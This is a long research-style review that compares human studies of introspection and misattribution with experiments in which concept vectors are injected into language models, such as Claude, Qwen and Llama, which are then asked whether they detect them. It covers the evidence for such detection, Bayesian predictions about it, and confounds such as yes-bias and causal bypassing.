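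Schachter and Singer thought that people feel aroused and then look for a label. Seth and Barrett instead think the brain is already guessing at the cause while it produces the feeling, so a wrong guess can change the feeling itself.

Parotta, Costantini and Ferri tested whether expecting a faster heartbeat can make people feel one that isn't happening. People tapped along to their heartbeats, or silently counted them, while a cue told them whether the next stimulus would be very painful or only slightly painful. They expected their hearts to speed up before the more painful one and reported that they had, but the recordings showed no such increase. The researchers call this an illusion, which may be right, but the participants might instead have felt nothing unusual and guessed, tapping or counting at the rate they assumed their hearts were beating.

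Researchers can separate feeling from guessing by varying the instructions, as *A Bayesian computational model reveals a failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates* does. Participants tapped along with their heartbeats, first guessing when they were unsure and then tapping only when they felt a beat. The researchers used a model to estimate how much weight each person gave to the heartbeat signal, and found that people with any of several psychiatric disorders did not adjust this weight as circumstances changed. But researchers infer the weight from the same responses they want to explain, so with enough freedom to choose it, they can make the theory fit almost any report.

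### Explaining one's own answers

People rarely say "I don't know" when someone asks why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that they usually arrive at a reason by judging what would plausibly cause such behaviour, not by observing their own minds. They would give much the same answer if asked about a stranger.

In one of their experiments, 81 male students memorised pairs of words. Some of the pairs were meant to make a particular answer more likely in a later task. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" would be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight such cues raised the frequency of their target answers, on average from 10% to 20%.

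The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs, although nearly everyone could remember nearly all of them. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mothers used it, or they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly whether the pairs had influenced them, about a third said yes. But their answers didn't match the pairs' real influence well. For one target word, 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced, and for others nobody reported any.

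The students were wrong to leave out a cause that demonstrably mattered, but the explanations they gave were not necessarily false. Since 10% of students gave the target answer without a cue, about half of the cued students who gave it would probably have done so anyway. A student might also have thought of Tide both because of the word pair and because his mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that a cue may be necessary for an answer without being sufficient.

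In an earlier experiment on arousal, Nisbett and Schachter gave men a fake pill, said it would cause palpitations and trembling, and then gave them increasingly strong electric shocks. These men tolerated four times as much current as men who had only the shock to blame for their symptoms. Yet only 3 of the 12 men interviewed said they had attributed any symptoms to the pill. In a typical answer, one man said he had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. Nisbett and Wilson thought the men couldn't observe their own reasoning, but the men who said they hadn't blamed the pill may have been right. Calvert-Boyanowsky and Leventhal argued that an accurate description of the symptoms may calm people whatever cause they blame.

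People also credit a plausible cause over the real one when the real one seems implausible. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. They could do it by attaching a weight to one cord and swinging it. When people got stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving, and most then solved the problem within a minute. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. These people all credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

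### Reasons for choices nobody made

Surgeons cut the main connection between the two hemispheres in split-brain patients to treat severe epilepsy. A picture on the left side of these patients' visual field reaches only the right hemisphere, while speech usually depends on the left. Experimenters can therefore control which hemisphere receives information about the true cause.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but the hemisphere that could speak had seen only the claw. He explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga calls the process that produces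 such explanations the "interpreter".

Gazzaniga reported a similar case involving emotion. After watching a frightening film that only her right hemisphere could see, a split-brain patient said she felt scared but didn't know what she had watched. She suggested that she might not like the room, or that Gazzaniga might be making her nervous. This is probably the clearest example of someone noticing a real state and attributing it to the wrong source. But very few people have had split-brain surgery, and they all had serious epilepsy beforehand, so it's hard to know how often healthy people do the same.

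Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this in ordinary people in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

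Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials. Including those who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26%. Participants noticed more switches when they had longer to look, but still missed most of them. They readily explained choices they hadn't made, and some mentioned features found only on the rejected face, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Independent raters found no differences in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those for real choices.

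The explanations of real choices may still have been true. Someone holding a photograph of a woman with earrings may sincerely like the earrings and have forgotten which face they pointed to. The choice also had no consequences, and people might be harder to fool about something they care about.

### Electrical stimulation of the brain

Surgeons sometimes apply a weak current to an awake patient's brain to find areas they must not damage. The current is more direct than a drug because it can produce an action or emotion without passing through the senses. *Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) described a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy. According to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*, the surgeons tested 85 sites, and in one small area of the left frontal lobe the current made her smile. A stronger current made her giggle, and a still stronger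 one made her laugh loudly.

She also felt amused, and although she knew the doctors were stimulating her brain, she explained her laughter each time by whatever she was looking at. When she was looking at a picture of a horse, she said the horse was funny. Another time she told the doctors, "You guys are just so funny... standing around."

José Delgado described a similar case in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). When he stimulated one patient's brain, the man turned his head and looked from side to side. The patient thought he was doing this himself and gave reasons such as looking for his slippers or hearing a noise. Delgado couldn't tell whether the man was making up a reason or the current had made him imagine a noise, in which case his explanation would have been honest and roughly correct.

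Other patients say they did not cause the actions that electrical brain stimulation produces. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield wrote in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) that when he made a patient's hand move, the patient would say, "I didn't do that. You did." *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth* (Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues, 2006) reports a patient who laughed without feeling amused when a different area, the right cingulate gyrus, was stimulated.

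The difference seems to depend on whether the current also produces the feeling or intention that normally goes with the action. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Michel Desmurget and colleagues, 2009) reports evidence for this. Patients felt a desire to move when part of their parietal cortex was stimulated, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved although their muscles were still. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move, but they denied having done so. Fried's patient felt amused when she laughed, so the laughter may not have seemed foreign to her. Similarly, Lindsey's model accepted the inserted word "bread" as intentional only when he had also injected the concept of bread.

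### When people explain themselves correctly

Nisbett and Wilson thought people would explain their own responses correctly when the true cause is easy to bring to mind and seems plausible, and when few other plausible causes are around. If a stranger hits you, you'll know why you dislike him. They also accepted that people know a great deal about their own sensations, plans and focus of attention. Their skepticism was about people's knowledge of the process that leads from a cause to a response.

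A correct explanation isn't enough to show that someone observes this process. Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a job application and judge the applicant. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then reported how each detail had influenced their judgements. Other people, who had not read the application, predicted the influence of the same details from a brief description.

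For judgements of intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' predictions correlated 0.98. For judgements of how likeable, sympathetic or flexible the applicant was, the women's correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Some researchers now apply a similar standard, called privileged access, to language models. But the experiment compared average reports with average effects, so a woman who correctly described her own unusual reasoning could still look wrong.

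Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, avoided this problem by studying each person separately. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two rental homes or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as size or plot. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each attribute, then compared the estimates with the weights the person reported.

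The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. People who considered only one attribute, and so only had to name it, raised these figures somewhat, but without those people the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. For homes, 147 decision scientists had expected only 0.44. The participants also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by reporting their weights more accurately than observers could guess them. The observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accurate guesses, but the correlation between their guesses and the true weights was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

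This is strong evidence that people sometimes know how they make decisions, although the conditions were favourable. The attributes were in plain view, the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they reported their reasons soon afterwards. They were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% identified the whole method correctly, against about 17% by chance. By contrast, people have no reason to consider memorised word pairs or switched photographs as influences while they are choosing. A person can therefore report accurately on what they deliberately weighed and still miss an influence that someone else introduced without their knowledge.

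## What the human evidence predicts for models

A person with a pounding heart has some evidence about its cause, but rarely enough to identify it, because exercise, fear and adrenaline all make a heart pound. The person's conclusion also depends on which causes seemed likely beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the evidence with these prior expectations, and it gives fairly specific predictions about language models.

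### Reports as inferences about causes

The rule is simplest when written as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a cause was at work, judged before seeing the evidence, divided by the probability that it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the cause was at work, divided by its probability if it wasn't. Multiplying the two gives the odds one should assign to the cause after seeing the evidence.

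People seem to follow something like this rule in perception. Ventriloquism works because the audience infers that a moving mouth and a voice have a single cause. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, tested a laboratory version in which 19 people saw a flash, heard a tone, or both, and said where each came from. The further apart the flash and the tone were, the less the flash shifted the tone's apparent position. A formula with four adjustable numbers, in which people weigh a common cause against separate causes, explained 97% of the variance in the answers, compared with 56% for a formula in which people always merge the two signals. On average, people gave a common cause a prior probability of 0.28, so the evidence had to favour it by about 2.6 to 1 before it became more likely than separate causes. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal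 Recalibration*, a 2026 review, calls this weighing of causes the dominant computational account of how people decide whether sensations belong together.

Explaining a bodily state in words is slower and more deliberate than locating a sound, so the formula may not fit it as well. Savage and colleagues suggest using it for such explanations too. In their example, someone who fears that stomach cancer will return may have a narrow prior, under which only stomach cramps seem to be a sign of it, or a broad one, under which tiredness and indigestion do as well.

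Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unusual internal signal appears in a language model on 40% of trials with an injection and on 2% of trials without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20. If the prompt gives an injection rate of 50%, as Lederman and Mahowald's does, the prior odds are 1 to 1. When the signal appears, the posterior odds are 20 to 1, and the model should assign a probability of 20/21, or about 95%, to an injection. If the model instead starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the same signal should raise the probability only to 20/1,019, or about 2%.

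A model that said yes whenever this probability passed 50% would detect 40% of injections in the first case and none in the second, even though its internal signal is equally good in both. Injections are rare outside experiments, so a denial is weak evidence that the model had no internal signal of one. If a model assigns a cause zero probability, no signal can change that, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

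"Belief" here means only a probability that a system encodes and that affects its behavior. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (2016) uses the word this way for brains, without implying that the beliefs are conscious. The rule describes what a model should infer, but real models may infer something else.

There is some evidence that steering changes beliefs of this kind. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers in character, for instance as a psychopath, while steering it towards or away from the same character. Their formula is roughly

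log odds of the character = starting value + effect of the vector + effect of the examples

and its predictions for steering strengths it had not been fitted to correlated 0.98 with the model's behaviour. With invented values of −4, +2 and +3, the log odds are 1, which is a probability of 73%. Examples worth +5 and no vector would give the same 73%, so the resulting belief does not reveal whether the vector or the text produced it. However, Bigelow and colleagues measured belief in the steered character, not belief in having been steered, and their formula breaks down for very strong vectors.

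### Seven predictions

The predictions below apply the odds rule to the human findings. The derivation is original to this report, and some of the findings it relies on are much better supported than others.

1. Models will detect injections more often than they identify them, and their wrong names will be words they tend to produce anyway. People who can't feel their heartbeats report the rate they assume hearts have. To detect an injection, a model only needs a signal that would be unlikely without one, but to name the concept it has to tell hundreds of candidates apart. If a faint signal favours "bread" over "apple" by 5 to 1, but the model is 50 times readier to say "apple", then "apple" wins by 10 to 1. Frequent near misses, such as "toast" for bread, would count against this prediction because they would show that some of the content was getting through.

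2. True information about the cause will improve reports. Men who knew what adrenaline would do to them were less affected by a cheerful companion, although the placebo results make that experiment hard to interpret. Savage and colleagues note that instructions influence people's attributions most in unfamiliar situations, and injections are unfamiliar to a model that has had no training on them. The kind of information should matter. Telling a model that injections are common raises its prior, which should increase false positives as well as detections. Telling it what an injection does should help it distinguish the two kinds of trial.

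3. A plausible rival cause will capture the attribution, as when Maier's participants credited the twirling weight instead of the swinging cord. Suppose that the injected concept is "oceans" and the prompt is about sailing, so that the signal now appears on 20% of trials without an injection. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2, and a model told that half of trials have an injection should believe in one at 67% instead of 95%. Some loss of confidence is therefore reasonable. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, use a picture as the rival cause, to test whether models can keep what they see apart from what a researcher injects.

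4. If nothing in the prompt hints at an injection, models will explain the state by the visible context or by an intention of their own. Fried's patient, laughing because of an electric current, said that a picture of a horse was funny. An injection starts with almost no prior probability here, so some other cause has to win. Intention is a strong candidate, because in Bigelow's formula a vector has the same effect as a leaning the model already had. But Penfield's patients disowned movements when the current moved a hand without making them want to move it. Models should similarly disown a word that a researcher forces on them without injecting the matching concept.

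5. Models will report middle doses best. The human evidence supports only half of this, since people given isoproterenol detected it more reliably as the dose rose, with no decline at the top dose. The other half comes from steering itself, because very strong vectors garble the output. There may also be a range below that point in which a model notices the state but mistakes what it is. When surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex, a weak current made patients want to move and a stronger one convinced them that they had moved.

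6. A delay between the state and the question will harm source attribution more than it harms the state's influence. This follows from the exercise experiment, in which people enjoyed an erotic film most when they were still aroused but thought they had recovered. It is the shakiest of the seven. In *The Insular Cortex Dynamically Maps Changes in Cardiorespiratory Interoception*, people kept reporting changes in their sensations after their heart rate had levelled off, which is nearly the opposite error. They had been watching for sensations throughout, so attention may explain the difference. Delay also means something else for a language model, whose stored activations don't fade as minutes pass. What grows is the amount of text between the state and the question.

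7. Practice will help, but mostly with states like those practised. Heartbeat feedback seems to have taught people only their usual heart rate, which is no use to them when the heart is doing something unusual. "Like those practised" can't mean only identical concepts, since Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained a model that detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training.

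### Where the comparison fails

A concept vector has a topic that can supply an explanation for its effects, while a person injected with adrenaline has to find the explanation for a pounding heart elsewhere. A random vector would be a closer match to adrenaline, because it disturbs the residual stream without representing anything. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected random vectors into Gemma3-27B in 150 trials, and the model never reported one, although it detected 45% of concept vectors of the same relative strength. The model may be unable to detect a disturbance that has no topic, or random vectors may disrupt the computation less.

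The topic also lets a model answer correctly without inspecting itself. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that an intervention can change a model's state and separately cause an accurate report of that state, which they call causal bypassing. For example, training a model to take risks may also store the fact that it is risk-seeking, and the model would still report this even if it stopped being risk-seeking. Another example is the bread vector making the model more likely to say "bread".

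The experiments in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected pain vectors into a model and asked it about either itself or a neutral passage by someone else. At the higher steering strength, both answers turned into the same kind of steered prose, so a mention of pain in the self-report was little evidence that the model had detected anything about itself.

Morris and Plunkett at first thought that detection escaped this problem, because an "all caps" vector has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. Derek, a commenter on their post, disagreed. He imagined a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In the next scene, Penfield is about to stimulate a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes and describe an aardvark, though the playwright sees no aardvark. A steered model might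 likewise say it detects an injection because that lets it mention the injected concept. Morris and Plunkett found the point persuasive and added a warning to the post.

Lindsey then ran a quick follow-up in which the prompt told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The results were similar, even though the model could now mention the injected concept after saying no. Lederman and Mahowald also found that when they stopped steering before the answer began, one of their models mentioned the concept much less often but detected injections about as often. If it had been saying yes only to introduce the concept, detections should have fallen too. These results make Derek's explanation less likely, at least for the models tested. A commenter suggested a harder test, telling the model that some trials contain thoughts about X and then injecting something else.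 A model that says yes only to introduce the injected concept would then have a reason to say no.

Bypassing could also make some of the seven predictions come true for the wrong reason. If a vector only pushes a model towards a word, middle doses will still produce the most correct names, because a weak push does nothing and a very strong one ruins the text. Testing rival causes is more informative. A prompt about sailing should make a steered model more likely to mention oceans. If it also makes the model less likely to report an injection, a simple push towards the word can't easily explain both effects.

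A language model has no separate sense organ, so the network in the injected state must also produce the report. It may have learned how to phrase the report from human writing, in which people often attribute their moods to whatever is in front of them. A model could therefore match predictions 3 and 4 by imitating people, even if it works nothing like them. But human writing contains no information about which trials include an injection, so imitation alone doesn't explain accurate detection.

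Philosophers disagree about whether introspection needs an inner sense. Singh and colleagues contrast the view that minds scan their own states with the view that people infer them much as they infer other people's. The odds rule fits the second view, which is easier to satisfy. They also observe that the injection is the only unusual thing about a trial in a standard injection experiment, so a model that merely noticed something odd would score as well as one that recognised an injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) accepts detection of an internal change as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. Under any of these definitions, a model that registers only that something is unusual must get its idea of the cause from another source, so it can easily misattribute the change.

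### Proprioception as an alternative

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, proposes a different human comparison, proprioception, which is the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving. It has its own receptors, which measure how long a muscle is and how fast it is stretching. An arm has a position whether or not anyone senses it. People learn to sense that position accurately partly by looking at the arm, but nobody can check an introspective report by looking.

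His main example concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A user can ask such a model which expert its router ranked highest for the word "cat" in layer 17. The question has a definite answer that doesn't appear in the text, and with 256 experts, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Human writing about feelings also seems unlikely to help the model answer.

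Geiping trained several open models on questions like this. Training changes the routing, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be true, and a model trained on it could learn only to guess from the text. He therefore took each correct answer from the same computation he was using to train the model. He also gave less weight to examples that a lookup table could answer from the word alone. The models learned to report their top expert and many other internal quantities, but not the share of routing weight the top expert received.

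Some routing decisions are near-ties, and tiny numerical differences can change which expert is chosen while the text stays the same. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts, but it identified the chosen one no better than chance. This is a problem for the proposal, because Geiping's definition requires a report to change when the state changes naturally and the text does not. However, when he forced a different routing, which was not part of the models' training, their answers mostly stayed better than chance. The models failed when he replaced the top expert with a random one.

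Proprioception is probably the better comparison for detection and practice, because it involves a state that others can check and that training can target. It also suggests that prediction 7 holds only if feedback comes from the model's actual state. One reason for this condition is that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports can produce causal bypassing, as *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found.

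The comparison with proprioception is less useful for misattribution. Geiping deliberately focuses on states that arise in normal operation and treats injected thoughts separately. People also use proprioception to sense where a limb is, but not what moved it. Delgado's patient knew that his head was turning but still thought he was looking for his slippers.

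## Experiments that ask a model whether something was injected

The most direct way to test whether a language model detects an injected state is to tell it that there may be one and then ask. Lindsey did this in an experiment Anthropic published in October 2025, and most later experiments either repeat his design or try to fix it.

### Lindsey's test of Claude

Lindsey used the same kind of prompt as in the bread example, telling the model that he would inject concepts on half of the trials and then asking about the injections. He wrote the model's reply to the announcement ("Ok.") himself. He tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words, varying the layer and the strength. To pass, an answer had to be coherent and report the injection before naming the right concept.

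Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, passing on about 20% of trials at the best setting, which was a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and a strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about equally well. The best setting was chosen after seeing the results, so the true rate there may be slightly lower. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false positives in 100 trials. A model with that record probably has an underlying false positive rate below 3%, so false positives can't account for the 20%.

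Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests, reported injections on many trials that had none. For one version, the most common topics in these false reports were "apple" and "elephant".

Lindsey also injected vectors with no known meaning. Opus 4.1 reported nothing until random vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. (The Gemma model that never reported a random vector for Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues may have needed a stronger injection.) Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. Opus 4.1 still named topics for these vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", but Lindsey could find no pattern in them. He suspects that the model made them up, though nobody can check the names without knowing what the vectors mean.

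He ran these experiments before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. Singh and colleagues note that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat them on the same models, because that requires access to the models' activations. The follow-up experiments below use open models instead, so the 20% figure describes Claude models from 2025 and is a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026.

### Detecting an injection but naming the wrong thing

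Lederman and Mahowald ran a much larger version of Lindsey's experiment, with 87,847 trials. They added 771 words to the original 50 and injected each word at 15 layers and five strengths in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and at eight layers and four strengths in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, worst to best layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Right name, worst to best layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
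| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Lindsey's 20% is comparable to the row for right names, since he also required the right name. The comparison favors the open models because these percentages leave out incoherent replies. The false positive counts are also weaker evidence than they look, since Qwen's true rate could still be as high as 10% after 30 clean trials.

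Qwen detected the most injections at layer 30 but correctly named the most at layer 70. Llama did best on both at layer 30, where it gave an acceptable name for roughly two in five of the injections it detected. So the models sometimes identify the injected content, but they detect injections far more often than they name them, consistent with prediction 1.

Another part of the prediction was that wrong names would be words the model tends to produce anyway. Qwen's results fit this. Of the 4,733 times it named an unrelated concept, 3,542 were "apple", a word that makes up only 0.003% of a standard collection of film and television subtitles. With no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word and 35% when asked for any noun, but only 2.4% when the prompt is "Pick a random word", so phrasing matters a great deal.

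"Apple" is also Llama's most common wrong guess, but this is harder to explain, because without an injection Llama gives the word a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word, and is more likely to say "Cloud". Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering itself may somehow favour "apple". Alternatively, "apple" may be a stock example of a thought, which would also explain why it appears in the false positives of an unreleased Claude model. One could test this by writing an affirmative answer into Llama's reply without injecting anything and seeing which topic it names.

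Apart from "apple", the wrong concepts Qwen named also look like defaults. They were more concrete than the injected concepts (4.06 versus 3.70 on a five-point scale) and more pleasant. The wrong concepts Llama named were more concrete, more pleasant and more common than the injected ones.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They base this partly on finding no relation between the wrong names and the injected concepts. However, their lenient grader marked a name wrong only if it was clearly unrelated to the concept, so this result was almost guaranteed. The better evidence is that right names were rare even with this grader. If models were detecting much of the content, near misses would have counted as right and raised the low end of that row well above 1%.

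### Separating the yes from the name

If the same process detects an injection and names the injected concept, anything that helps or harms one ability should do the same to the other. Lederman and Mahowald ran three more experiments to test whether detection and naming can change independently.

In the first, they replaced the model's "Ok." with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." A model that judged only from the text might take this odd reply as a sign of an injection, but neither model reported an injection when there was none. When there was one, this priming increased correct naming more than it increased detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in detection was 11.4 points. Llama's largest gains were 9.3 points in naming and 7.8 points in detection.

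Most likely, a model that already suspects an injection looks for a topic and finds the one strange word in the conversation. The model's inference is sensible, but anyone reading the transcript could make it. Priming helped both detection and naming, by similar amounts in Llama, so the experiment doesn't show that the two are fully separate.

The second experiment stopped steering before Qwen's answer began. Detection was almost unchanged, but Qwen mentioned the concept less. The drop came at layers 50 to 90, so many of the correct names at those layers must have come from the vector pushing Qwen towards a word as it wrote.

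At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the steering made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. These include the layers where its detections are most credible, so continued steering can't explain why Qwen names the concept correctly there. Steering during the question leaves traces in the model's stored activations, and those traces can carry content. Lederman and Mahowald accept this but point out that content can persist and affect a model's words without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

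The third experiment measured how far into a reply Qwen named the injected concept. Wrong names came after about 12 words. Correct names came later, after about 15 words with injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. Qwen's answer that something had been injected was often clear from the first token. Lederman and Mahowald think that Qwen says "apple" early unless the steering has acted long enough to push it towards the right word. After 43 steered words, a model may also have written enough about the concept to infer it from its own text, which Lindsey wouldn't count as introspection. But some of the delay may come from style, if replies that describe a thought before naming it are both longer and more often right.

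Forced identification, where the experimenters supply the "yes" themselves, can produce much higher scores. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested it on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models with a different design from the ones above, using injections eight times the size of the average normal activation. The injected concept became the most probable next word for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. In Mamba-3, for example, the injection raised "lightning" from 18,967th place to first. The models could not answer "no", so these scores measure how well a strong vector can determine the next word.

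### Does an injection just make models say yes?

The yes could have an equally dull explanation. A model chooses between "yes" and "no" by giving each a score, called a logit. If d is the logit for yes minus the logit for no, and we ignore all other words, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Suppose that an injection adds 4 to d whatever the question is. These numbers are invented:

| Question | d before | P(yes) before | d after | P(yes) after |
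|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | 12% | 2 | 88% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −9 | 0.01% | −5 | 0.7% |

This model would appear to detect injections while still giving a sensible answer about the Earth, even though the injection had the same effect on both questions.

Lindsey ran the usual check with plain questions, and injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to them more often. But he reported how often it said yes, which can miss a large shift in d, as the table shows. The physicist Victor Godet raised this problem in *Introspection or confusion?*. He asked the 22-billion-parameter model Mistral Small whether it detected an injected thought and whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. As he increased the steering, d rose in much the same way for both questions. Over a range of strengths, the model said yes only to the first question, as in the table.

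Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found an even closer match in Llama 3.1 8B. They counted any increase in d as a detection, which gave 97.3% accuracy at the best setting. But the average increase was 3.19 on the question about injections and 3.22 on plain questions with the answer no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999. Since d started at −3.96, even the larger increase left it negative on average, still favoring no.

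*Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open models from five families. On average, the shift towards yes was no larger for the question about injections than for questions of fact. The post suggests that steering makes a model less certain, which moves d towards zero from either side. To test this, the post reverses the questions, asking for instance whether the Earth is round. In several models, the injection then pushed the answer towards no, which an ordinary bias towards yes can't explain. In others, it pushed the answer towards yes. The difference between the two kinds of question also varied widely across models. In one small Qwen model, the shift was 4.14 larger for the question about injections, while in Qwen-32B it was 2.83 larger for the questions of fact.

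The post also describes a mismatch test, which injects one concept, such as masquerades, and asks whether the model detects a thought about another, such as oceans. No model was significantly more likely to say yes when the concepts matched. The post presents this as evidence against introspection, but a model that could detect injections without recognising their content would give the same result. The test is therefore evidence that these models can't accurately name the injected concept, but it doesn't settle whether they can detect an injection. Commenters discussing the test agreed that it would have to be repeated on Claude to settle anything about Lindsey's results, and that only Anthropic could do that.

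These critics all asked for a one-word answer, which may have affected their results. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, mention a pilot test in which asking for only a yes or no significantly reduced detection. They think this supports the explanation Derek also gives, that a steered model says yes in order to mention the concept. But Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in Lindsey's follow-up, which removed that incentive. Whatever the reason for the drop, one-word questions probably get fewer yeses than Lindsey's original wording would.

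### Control questions closer to the real one

Lederman and Mahowald asked their two large models 20 plain questions while steering each model with the ten concepts it had detected most often. Among the questions that Qwen normally answers with no, only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" got many yeses, at 22.7%. Qwen also tends to guess "apple". The other such questions stayed below 3%. Llama's only notable lapse was to say that snakes have eyelids, at 11.2%.

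They also estimated the balance between yes and no inside the network, which partly answers the complaint about measuring only rates. On the plain questions, steering mostly left this balance unchanged or moved it towards no, though it moved modestly towards yes in later layers. On the question about injections, the balance moved strongly towards yes, even in trials where the model answered no. If steering merely made these models uncertain, the balance should have moved towards yes on the plain questions as well.

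A plain question is still a poor control for a question as strange as whether a thought was injected. Closer controls kept the announcement that something would happen on half of the trials. In one, Qwen was told it might be given the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. At layer 30 and strength 6, it answered yes 29% of the time. It also answered yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

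Such answers were always rarer than claims to detect an injected thought at the same layers, but they were common enough to matter. If the question about hands measures the bias correctly, subtracting its 29% from the 53.9% detection rate at layer 30 leaves a little under half of the detections. This estimate is rough because the 53.9% is an average over several injection strengths. It may also be too high, since a model has better reasons to deny having hands than to deny an injection, so the same bias could produce fewer yeses to the question about hands.

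In another control, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, whose conversation it could read. At many layers, steered Qwen said yes about the other model about as often as it did about itself, though it had no evidence either way. They therefore focused on layers and steering strengths where it said yes mainly about itself. In an earlier version of their paper, they took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. Then they found that Qwen also rarely said yes about itself when the prompt was about as long as the one about the other model, so prompt length could explain the gap. With a shorter prompt about another model, Qwen still said yes less often than it did about itself at many layers, but that prompt used an unfamiliar chat format, and they no longer have much confidence in their earlier claim.

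### Asking where instead of whether

A general bias towards answering yes can't help a model identify which of several sentences a researcher altered. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet showed models five short sentences and injected a vector into one of them. He wrote the start of the reply, which stated that the model had detected an injected thought, and left the model to supply the sentence number. With injections at layer 18, Gemma 3 27B was right 98% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This was the best result from many layers and is based on only 50 answers, but models with a few billion parameters also scored above chance in larger tests. Godet had been sceptical about introspection in language models and wrote that the result had changed his mind "quite a bit".

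Hahami and colleagues used ten sentences and moved the injection through every position, so a bias toward a particular number couldn't raise the model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes answers had carried no information about whether there was an injection, located the sentence with the injection up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could do this only for injections in early layers, and from about layer 11 onwards it did no better than guessing.

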